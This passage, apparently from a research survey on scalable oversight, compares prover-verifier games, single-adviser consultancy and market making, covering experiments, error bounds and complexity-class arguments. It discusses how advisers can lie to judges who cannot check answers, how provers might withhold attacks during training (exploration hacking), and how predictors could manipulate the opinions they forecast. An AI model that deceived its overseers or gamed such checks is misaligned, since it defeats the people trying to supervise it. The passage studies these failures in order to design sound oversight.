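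This bound tolerates imperfect training much better than the one for prover-estimator debate, which in the earlier example required training to end within 0.00004 of the best reward. But this bound is useful only if the developer knows that *s* is small. A developer who kept the verifier as a gate after training would also need to know this.

Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by training new sneaky provers against frozen verifiers, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still beat a verifier a tenth of that size until the fourth round after the initial one. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. A successful attack gives a lower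 bound on *s*, but failed attacks don't give an upper bound.

Exploration hacking could make *s* look smaller than it is. If a sneaky prover withheld its most effective attacks during training, the verifier would be unprepared for them, and later test attacks by the same model could also omit them.

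## Consultancy, with one AI adviser and one judge

In consultancy, a judge hears from one AI adviser, may question it and then decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a baseline for debate. They designed it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the model may be arguing for something false and the judge can't look up the truth.

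Researchers use two versions of consultancy. In assigned consultancy, the adviser must defend the answer it is given, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser picks its own answer. Only open consultancy could serve as an oversight scheme, because an adviser with an assigned answer cannot choose to be honest. Assigned consultancy is useful for testing how a judge would cope with an adviser that lied.

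### The case for a single adviser

Consultancy needs the fewest resources of the schemes because the developer trains only one model, without an opponent, a tree of sub-questions or a series of helpers. The convergence claim in the safety case is also simpler. If the judge stays fixed, the developer only has to show that the adviser's reward is close to the highest it could get, rather than that two changing models have reached an equilibrium.

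Consultancy also resembles how people already use AI advice. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deployed model's overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept that one model's answer. Most people would not set up a debate to ask a chatbot about a contract, for example. If consultancy worked, training would closely resemble everyday use, and evidence from one would apply more easily to the other.

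Consultancy uses less AI than debate, but it doesn't save human time. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges needed four rounds on average with a human adviser, compared with 2.7 for a debate, and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies.

### Why rewarding persuasion doesn't reward honesty

Suppose the adviser's reward is the judge's final confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1. The table shows invented rewards for three questions.

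| | The judge can check the answer | The judge can't check the answer | The judge has a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argues for the true answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Adviser argues for the false answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain from honesty | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

The two rewards for a question come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. When the judge can't check the answer, the adviser is equally convincing whether it lies or tells the truth, so it loses no reward by lying. It gets a higher reward for lying when the judge has a misconception. Consultancy therefore has no result showing that the adviser is honest in equilibrium.

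In debate, the opponent is rewarded for exposing a lie. If it lowers the judge's confidence in the false answer from 0.8 to 0.3, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.7. In consultancy, no other AI has this incentive, so the judge can ask questions but has to know which ones would expose the lie.

Honesty would earn the adviser more reward if the judge met one extra condition. The best argument for the true answer must always convince the judge more, by some margin *m*, than the best argument for any false answer. The judge doesn't have to be especially accurate, since one who ends up 40% confident in true answers and 20% confident in false ones would still reward honesty.

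This condition would also give an error bound of *s* + *g*/*m*, where *g* is again the shortfall from the best possible average reward and *s* is the share of questions on which the condition fails. If *s* is 2%, *m* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.004, the bound is 4%. But the margin has to hold against the most persuasive lie that training could produce, and nothing in consultancy makes the judge that good. Prover-verifier training tries to produce such a judge by exposing it to sneaky provers, but it needs known correct answers.

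Assigned consultancy gives a rough measure of the margin. Suppose the adviser gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise. The judge is right whenever an honest adviser wins or a dishonest one loses. If advisers are honest half the time and the judge is right on a share *A* of questions, honest advisers get 2*A* − 1 more reward on average than dishonest ones. This difference is 0 when the judge's accuracy is 50% and 0.5 when it is 75%.

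### Experiments with a hidden text

Michael and colleagues had judges answer difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the experts (the advisers and debaters) could read. The experts could show the judges short quotations, which the software verified. Nineteen people, many of them experienced debaters, took turns as experts and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after assigned consultancy.

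Human advisers who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, whereas a debating opponent could have quoted it.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy seemed to work about as well as debate because GPT-4 was bad at deception, and we can't rely on that as models improve.

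*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and made the AI experts more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to win. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges reached 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Making the experts more persuasive raised the AI judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy.

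The AI judges probably did poorly partly because they were gullible. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that the judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. If half the advice is wrong, a judge who accepts 90% of it can be right at most 60% of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be less agreeable. They then trained one small Llama 3 model to win debates before this judge and another to persuade it as a lone adviser. In the consultancy setup, the judge read the adviser's two speeches but couldn't ask questions. Of the early experiments, this one is the most relevant to a safety case because it tested what a model learns from each reward.

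Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. With consultancy training, the judge sided with the adviser in about half of cases, up from 36%, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The trained adviser seemed to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

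The researchers also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge the models hadn't been trained against. Versions of the debater that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For the adviser, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Assigned consultancy handicaps the judge, who hears only the wrong side half the time. Arnesen and colleagues measured how much this matters by having the adviser argue for both answers in separate speeches:

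- One adviser, arguing for one answer: 68% accuracy
- Both answers, with the judge scoring each case separately and the researchers averaging the scores: 72%
- Both answers, with the judge reading the two cases together: 75%
- Debate: 77%

Hearing both sides accounted for 7 of the 9 points in the gap between consultancy and debate. Answering the opponent's arguments seems to have added little, and one-round debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-round ones. But only the model trained to debate made the judge more accurate as the model improved. An opponent may affect what a model learns in training more than how well a judge does on a given question.

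Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on hiding a text from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Some tasks had a hidden text. In others, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything, and often its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, so a hidden text isn't necessary for that advantage. But debate's advantage over a judge working alone was small or absent on tasks without a hidden text, so it mostly depends on having one.

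The same researchers also looked at open consultancy. Their adviser, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of written questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Because the adviser was usually right, judges often did as well overall as in a comparable form of debate, and sometimes better. But judges were about equally convinced when the adviser had picked a wrong answer as when it had picked a right one, while in debate they caught far more of the wrong answers.

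*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows why overall accuracy is misleading here. If the judge always accepts the adviser's answer, the judge's accuracy equals the adviser's, which would be more than 90% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing answers to school mathematics problems. But this judge rewards a lie as much as the truth, so the adviser would have no reason to stay honest in further training.

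The open-consultancy result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kenton and colleagues obtained it by selecting existing assigned-consultancy conversations in which the adviser happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen. The questions the adviser got wrong were probably harder than average, so the comparison doesn't show how the judge would respond to a true and a false answer to the same question.

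Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues directly measured the incentive to tell the truth by having AI models argue for each answer in turn and comparing the rewards. They used 100 school mathematics problems and a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and gave some of the advisers a calculator. On their scale, 2 is the strongest possible incentive, and 0 means that lying and telling the truth are rewarded equally.

| What the judge heard | Incentive to tell the truth |
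|---|---|
| Nothing (the model is rewarded for agreeing with the judge's own view) | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy did much worse than a single argument with no questions. The researchers suspect that the conversation gave the adviser more opportunities to manipulate the judge. The experiment was small and used one weak judge, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that questioning will keep an adviser honest.

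### Newer models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 as adviser and debater and no hidden text. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Assigned consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

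That supports debate, but not as strongly as the two trends suggest. The group that began 10 points ahead ended 9 points behind. Each group had around 100 people or fewer, so the final difference could be due to chance.

The AI judges didn't show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell under both schemes after it heard from the stronger model, from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy and from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate. Consultancy also weakened the beliefs that the researchers had given the judge. The judge's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when they had told it something true about the topic, and rose from 11% to 21% when they had told it something false.

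The size of the gap can also depend on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues tested weaker judges on code and logic, and found that part of debate's original advantage came from a prompt that made the lone judge too suspicious. With a simpler prompt and a larger judge, debate still had a 7.3-point advantage on their combined score.

The last column of this table applies the 2*A* − 1 formula to the main results.

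| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with assigned consultancy | Average gain from honesty in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges | 84% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts, human judges | 78% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Arnesen and colleagues, AI judge | 77% | 68% | 0.36 |
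| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 58% | 49% | about 0 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 79% | 77% | 0.53 |

An adviser usually gets more reward on average for being honest than for lying, but a safety case needs this to be true on nearly every question. An average gain of 0.5 could mean that the adviser gains 0.5 from honesty on every question, or 1 on half the questions and nothing on the rest. In the second case, the adviser could lie on half of all questions without losing any reward.

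### A judge who runs checks

The review by small checks that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the single adviser but gives no weight to a persuasive reply. Two error rates determine how much each passed check is worth:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *e* is the highest chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly.

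In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most *p* = *q* + *e*(1 − *q*). The review starts with a score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*p*, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts the claim only once the score reaches 20. If they run out of time first, they reject it.

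This works because a false claim passes at most a share *p* of the time, and passing multiplies the score by 1/*p*, so the score can't rise on average. Because it also starts at 1, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The person can also choose questions based on earlier replies, provided the limit on *q* still holds.

In the paper's main example, an adviser claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. With ten sessions, the organiser can list 100 requirements: one availability check for each session, plus a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the adviser for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If there is a conflict, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding it, so *q* is 99%.

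If the organiser makes a mistake on up to 10% of checks, *p* is 99.1%. Each pass multiplies the score by only about 1.009, so the organiser needs 332 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. The next table shows how the numbers change when each check is more likely to expose a false claim. It assumes that an honest adviser always supplies what the check needs.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Passes needed if *e* is 10% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | Passes needed if *e* is 1% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
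|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 53% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 32 | 3% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 332 | practically 0% | 302 | 5% |

The method is therefore practical only when each check is both revealing and easy. Splitting up the work can make the checks easier. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, a person who multiplies the matrices directly is assumed to have a 6% chance of making a mistake, which is above the 5% target. Five of the random-vector checks described earlier take the same total effort and reduce the chance of accepting a false result to 3.3%.

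The method is meant for reviewing finished answers, but a developer could also use acceptance as the adviser's reward, which would meet the condition on the judge that ordinary consultancy does not. If checks expose a false claim half the time and the rate of human error is 1%, a true answer receives an average reward of at least 0.95 and a false one at most 0.05, so the margin *m* is 0.9. If every question had a true answer that the adviser could support with such checks, and training ended within 0.02 of the best possible reward, the adviser would be wrong on at most 2.2% of questions.

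Whoever applies the method has to supply and justify both error rates for each kind of task. The structure of the task sometimes determines *q*, for example when the organiser draws at random from a complete list. The human error rate is harder to justify, because the limit on it must hold after any conversation, including one in which the adviser replies accurately but in words that make the check easy to get wrong. An average over many people and tasks wouldn't establish that limit.

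Zhang and colleagues haven't tested people. Their simulations used AI judges that questioned an adviser freely, without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On difficult science questions, one judge accepted 6% of deliberately wrong answers, and 9% when the adviser had instructions to keep its defence convincing and knew that the judge was a smaller model. On a harder exam, the same judge accepted 32% of the adviser's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. That difference could be chance, but there is no evidence here that free questioning would have rewarded the adviser for being right.

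## Market making and predictions of a judge's settled opinion

In consultancy, the model that persuades the judge also supplies the answer. Market making splits these jobs between two models. The adversary shows a person arguments, and the predictor forecasts what that person will finally believe. After training, the developer deploys the predictor and discards the adversary. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) developed the idea from debate, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies it as a variant of debate.

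### Forecasts and arguments

For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will say yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes whatever it expects to move the person's opinion furthest from that forecast, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecasts stop changing or they run out of rounds.
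5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Let *p* be a forecast, *p′* the next forecast and *h* the person's final probability. Training tries to make these two losses as small as possible at each step:

- Predictor: −*h* log *p* − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)
- Adversary: −|*p′* − *p*|

The predictor minimizes its loss by forecasting the person's final opinion, while the adversary minimizes its own by making an argument that changes the forecast as much as possible. Suppose the predictor starts at 70%, an argument brings it down to 40%, and the person ends up at 35%. The adversary's loss is −0.3, and the predictor's is 0.91 for the first forecast and 0.65 for the second. With more training, the predictor should learn to forecast 35% from the start, and the argument would no longer change the forecast.

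For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability for every answer the person might write.

Hubinger compares the forecast to a price in a prediction market, where a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens. Suppose the shares cost 60 cents, and a trader with $12 can do something that raises the event's probability to 90%. The trader can buy 20 shares and then act, which makes the shares worth $18 on average, for an average profit of $6. A trader with $12 who could lower the probability to 30% would buy "no" shares at 40 cents and make $9 on average. If the price stays at 60 cents while traders are free to do this, it presumably already reflects everything they could do. In market making, the traders' actions are arguments, so a stable forecast should reflect every argument the adversary could make.

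### Why it might improve on debate

In a debate over an open-ended question, the judge hears the case for two answers. Hubinger argues that market making should take into account every potentially convincing argument, including those for answers that neither debater would have chosen. Its result should therefore be closer than debate's to what the judge would believe after considering everything.

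Market making may also make it easier to check that a model isn't planning ahead. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it pursues only its immediate objective. A debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate but shouldn't sacrifice one debate for gain in a later one, so an inspector would have to work out how far ahead it is planning. In market making, neither model needs to look beyond the current step, so any sign of planning would be a warning.

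The adversary has a reason to plan ahead. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying an informant whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. Suppose the informant knows how 100 coins landed, and the buyer pays $1 for each unit of change in their estimate of the number of heads. Revealing all the coins at once would change the estimate by about 4 on average and earn about $4. Revealing them one at a time would change it by half a head each time and earn $50 in total. Paul Christiano concluded that this made the scheme unworkable. A myopic adversary would reveal everything at once because the immediate payment is larger.

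Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help enforce myopia. It would forecast whether a person would conclude that either model was planning ahead, and the developer would add a penalty based on that forecast. The developer could also keep a copy of each round's adversary so that later versions could question it and expose its lies. These safeguards depend on tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, and the developer must make two models safe.

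### Adding up a long list

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that market making would need much longer transcripts than debate. Suppose the person must find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. Two debaters can settle this in 10 rounds by halving the list each time, as in the prime-counting debate. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list, so the adversary must show all 1,023 additions.

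The difference arises because a debate judge only has to decide which side has the better argument, while the person in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments they have read.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own forecasts. The person would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor's most likely answer is *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

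If the predictor gives 8 for each half of the list 3, 5, 2, 6 but 15 for the whole list, the adversary can show the person the two 8s, and the person will change the answer to 16. The predictor can avoid this only by giving 16 from the start. The same reasoning applies to the halves, and to lists of any length. Once the adversary has nothing left to correct, the predictor gives the right sum immediately, and the person needs only one addition to confirm it. Hubinger thought this would extend to any problem a computer can solve.

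This is an honest-equilibrium result, but it requires the person to trust forecasts they can't check. Early in training, many of those forecasts will be wrong, and the adversary can cite them too. Shah pointed out that the proof also needs every question to depend on smaller ones. Otherwise, wrong answers can support each other, as they can in amplification. For example, the adversary could cite a forecast that 2 + 5 = 8 to justify "8 − 5 = 2", and then cite a forecast that 8 − 5 = 2 to justify "2 + 5 = 8". With longer equations, the person might be able to check the rearrangement but not the sums.

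Hubinger answered that a person could, in theory, insist on smaller questions for anything computable, and that in practice some other argument would probably break the circle. Shah compared the theoretical point to saying that people could, in theory, specify a perfect reward. Another participant expected people to find a forward calculation more convincing than a roundabout one, so that correct answers would gradually spread from short lists to long ones, but thought this much less natural for questions with no obvious simpler version, which probably include most questions that need scalable oversight.

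### Opinions that settle in the wrong place

An opinion that no further argument would change can still be false. Hubinger acknowledged that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every reply. He thought market making would probably settle on better answers than debate, but said he didn't believe this very strongly.

Forecasts can also stop changing because the adversary has run out of ideas. If an obfuscated argument has convinced the person and the adversary can't find the flaw, the forecast will look as stable as if the argument were sound. Another commenter worried that an opening message could persuade the person to believe something false and ignore all later arguments, so that no reply could correct the mistake. The commenter noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

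Some questions might take far too long to settle. One participant asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had asked such a system whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still dispute centuries later. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor might learn to report a half-formed opinion. Hubinger preferred to continue until forecasts converged, but said he couldn't predict what the model would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in training. He guessed that scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model.

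### Opinions that may never settle

Shah also doubted that training would reach an honest equilibrium. To put numbers on his example, suppose the question is how many of 1,000 coins show heads, and the answer is 520. Both models can see all the coins, but the person sees only one new coin per round, for 20 rounds. The person estimates the total by counting the heads they have seen and assuming that half of the remaining coins are heads.

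If the adversary reveals coins at random, the person's estimate will end up close to 500. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting about 500, even though it has access to the right answer, 520. It can't predict which coin will come next, so each reveal changes its forecast by about half a head, and the adversary earns a reward every round.

Given enough rounds, the adversary could reveal every coin. But if the predictor expected that, it would predict 520 from the start, and the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary could do better by being unpredictable, for example by revealing a random coin in some rounds and nothing in others.

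Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite forecasts, as with the list of numbers, so the arguments wouldn't all have to fit in the transcript. He added that a properly myopic adversary would treat the predictor as fixed and choose the best argument for the current step, without considering how its habits affect what the predictor expects. Shah still guessed that ordinary training would fail to reach the truth in the coin example, even with unlimited data. Hubinger agreed that training would need some extra constraint to guarantee the right kind of myopia. Shah considered writing a simple program to test this, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

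Even Hubinger's ideal adversary might not keep the predictor honest. Suppose there are enough rounds to reveal every coin, and the predictor predicts 520 whatever the adversary argues. The adversary then gets no reward for any argument, so it has no incentive to keep revealing coins. If it stops, the person's estimate goes back toward 500, and training lowers the predictor's forecast too. An honest equilibrium can exist in this case, but the adversary's reward does nothing to maintain it.

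### When a forecast changes the opinion

The adversary chooses its argument after seeing the predictor's forecast and may quote that forecast to the person, so the forecast can influence the opinion it is supposed to predict.

The predictor's loss is based on a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that honesty is the best strategy. That guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where forecasts do affect outcomes.

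For example, suppose the person ends up at 60% if the predictor predicts 60%, and each 10 points the predictor adds raises the person's opinion by 5 points. A forecast of 60% is then accurate and gives a loss of 0.67. If the predictor predicts 82%, the person ends up at 71%, and the loss is 0.64. Exaggerating lowers the loss despite the 11-point error, because a more extreme opinion is easier to predict.

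Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every scoring rule that normally makes honesty strictly best. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never accurate. With two possible outcomes, a developer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. But the stakes then vary enormously between forecasts, which makes such rules impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, which is a problem for market making on open-ended questions.

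Accurate forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. If a person's opinion depends on the forecast in a similar way, the predictor could be perfectly accurate and still determine what the person ends up believing.

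This problem arises only if the model takes its own influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that training methods that treat the outcome as fixed can lead to accurate forecasts, and Hubinger's version of myopia would have the same purpose. But a model might learn to search for forecasts that score well, or it might learn from historical data and then behave differently once it can affect events.

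*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes making two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to forecast, the accuracy of every predictor rises equally, so its own score doesn't change.

The remedy works with conditional forecasts of what would happen under each possible action. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor would get its best score by forecasting exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and most would die. Asking for separate forecasts with and without care doesn't help if there is only one predictor. It can falsely forecast that care would raise the risk, and nobody will find out because the hospital won't provide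 the care. A competing predictor can win on accuracy by forecasting the true 20%, because the hospital will then provide the care and see the result.

Hudson proved that this competition leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it, given suitable rules for choosing an action. In experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to steer decisions toward predictable results, while those trained with it did not.

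The proof assumes that all predictors have the same information. To use the remedy in market making, a developer would also need forecasts of what the person would believe after each possible message, and nobody appears to have tried this. Even if the remedy worked, it would make the predictor honest about the person's opinion, which could still be wrong.

### The language-model experiments

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) presents a small demonstration in which open-weight language models play both roles, but it does not implement the training steps.

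In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on 16 models, again without training. They prompted a model to answer a question with a probability, then prompted the same model to write a one-sentence argument that would change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after 10 judgements, or once the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

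The table shows the average change in accuracy between a model's first and last judgement, in percentage points.

| Model family | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | Common-sense reasoning | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

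Results varied widely around the averages. The biggest gain in accuracy was 20.1 points, for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on the justice questions. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, including four of the five tests for each of the two gpt-oss models. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but give no table of results for that comparison.

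The experiment left out most of Hubinger's design. There was no human judge, so the model predicted the right answer instead of a person's final opinion. Neither loss function was used for training, and the adversary was instructed not to make up information. The stopping rule was also so loose that probabilities of 42%, 52% and 60% would count as settled, even though they change the answer from no to yes.

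The results suggest that many models answer better after considering objections. The only baseline was the model's first judgement, so some of the gain may come from having more chances to think. The experiment doesn't show what either model would learn from the rewards, which a safety case based on the training signal would have to establish.

### Is there an error bound?

Nobody appears to have published an error bound for market making. For yes-or-no questions, a bound that depends on the person being right is fairly easy to derive. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the person's final probability for the correct answer is less than 50% plus *m*. Let *g* be the average difference between the loss on the predictor's opening forecast and the loss it would get by matching the person's final opinion exactly, which is the lowest possible. On the remaining questions, the predictor can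 favour the wrong answer only if its forecast differs from the person's final opinion by at least *m*, which adds at least 2*m*² to its loss. It is therefore wrong on at most *s* + *g*/(2*m*²) of questions. If *s* is 2%, *m* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.002, the bound is 4.5%.

A developer could estimate *g* without knowing any correct answers, by running the full procedure on randomly chosen questions and comparing the predictor's opening forecasts with people's final opinions. This is an advantage over schemes in which nobody can tell how close training has come to the best possible reward. But *s* would remain unknown, and the adversary has no incentive to make it small, because it gets the same reward for moving someone away from the truth as toward it.

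Citing forecasts also lets errors build up, as they do in amplification. In the list example, if the predictor mispredicts the person's final answer on a fraction δ of lists of each length, the error rate for lists of 1,024 numbers could reach 2,047δ. Keeping this worst case below 5% would require δ to be below about one in 41,000.

The closest published result concerns a different kind of predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI that developers never reward for the consequences of its predictions, and whose estimates of harm help determine which outputs are blocked. The paper bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor, focusing on harms that require many wrong predictions or very large errors. The bound is reassuring only if one quantity in it is small, which the paper argues is likely but doesn't prove.

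## Whether reliable oversight needs two competing AIs

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares oversight schemes by the hardest problems they could solve. In one of its proofs, a person who checks one small addition can rely on the sum of a list of more than a thousand numbers. The comparison ranks plain debate near the bottom, which would make debate an odd choice for a safety case if the comparison were a good guide to practice. In 2026, cryptographers raised a more serious challenge to debate, with protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a checker and no second AI argues against it.

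### Ranking the schemes by complexity class

A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory. The limit sets how fast the time or memory needed can grow as problems get longer. In the class P, for example, solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, so doubling the length might multiply the time by four or eight. Hubinger models the human overseer as a program that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, but can also ask the AI questions.

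A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in that class, the person has a strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly. The person doesn't need to be able to check the answers. The table includes Hubinger's later corrections.

| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solving time grows at a manageable rate | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Memory grows at a manageable rate, but time may not | Debate |
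| EXP | Solving time may grow exponentially | Market making, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Solutions may be exponentially long, and checking one may take exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | A computer can settle the problem eventually | Amplification and market making with pointers |

Each class contains all the ones above it. In cross-examination, a debater can ask its opponent a series of questions, and the opponent must answer each one without seeing its other answers. Pointers are short references to texts that may be too long for anyone to read.

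Slightly simplified, the proof for amplification starts with a computer whose memory is a row of cells, where each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A person has to say what cell 7 contains after 2^100 steps. Nobody could run the computer for that long, but the question is short, because 2^100 has only 31 digits. The person asks the model what cells 6, 7 and 8 contained one step earlier and applies the rule. The model's answers about that step must match what a person would say after asking about the step before it, and so on back to step 0, where the person can read the cells from the problem itself. Every question is about an earlier time than the question it came from, so wrong answers can't support each other in a circle. A model with no training error must therefore be right about every step.

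Hubinger's first proof for amplification put the computer's whole memory into each question, so it covered only problems with a manageable amount of memory. Asking about one memory cell at a time removes that limit.

### Why the ranking is weak evidence

The proof needs a model that makes no mistakes over 2^100 steps. Suppose the model instead fails to match its training target on a share δ of questions. Each answer depends on three others, so by the worst-case formula used earlier for amplification, the error rate could reach about 5.2 billion times δ after only 20 steps. To keep the error rate below 5%, δ would have to be under about one in 100 billion.

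Commenters on Hubinger's post raised a more general version of this problem. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can train a model to the optimum that the proofs describe. If so, the existing safety arguments for these schemes, which are about models at that optimum, would not show that real models are safe. One reply was that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a training method is more trustworthy if someone has proved that it works with unlimited data and computation. Another reply was that developers need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

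The model of the human is also only approximate. One commenter said they could solve small cases of problems that probably lie outside P, but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, while people have fixed limits on time and attention. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as analogies that help show how powerful the schemes are in theory.

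Debate's proof seems to be a better analogy for real use than the other schemes' proofs. Its debaters narrow a disagreement until a judge can settle it, which is also the reason to expect debate to reward honesty in practice. The proofs for the other schemes have people simulate a computer one step at a time, and nobody plans to use those schemes that way.

The objection about unreachable optima applies to debate too, since the 2018 theorem also assumes unlimited computation. But researchers have since proved results for debaters with limited computation, including an error bound. Nobody appears to have proved similar results for the schemes that reach EXP.

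### Human judgement as a black box

A 1992 result by Adi Shamir seems to make the second debater unnecessary. Shamir proved that a weak checker can use an interactive proof with a single untrusted prover to decide any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can decide.

Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The second formula also gives a result for numbers other than 0 and 1. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, it gives −7.

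The checker uses these extra values to catch lies. Suppose the prover claims that a long calculation simplifies to a certain polynomial, which is a formula made of sums and products. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 values. If the prover's polynomial is wrong, a checker that picks one of a million values at random has at least a 99.999% chance of finding a mismatch.

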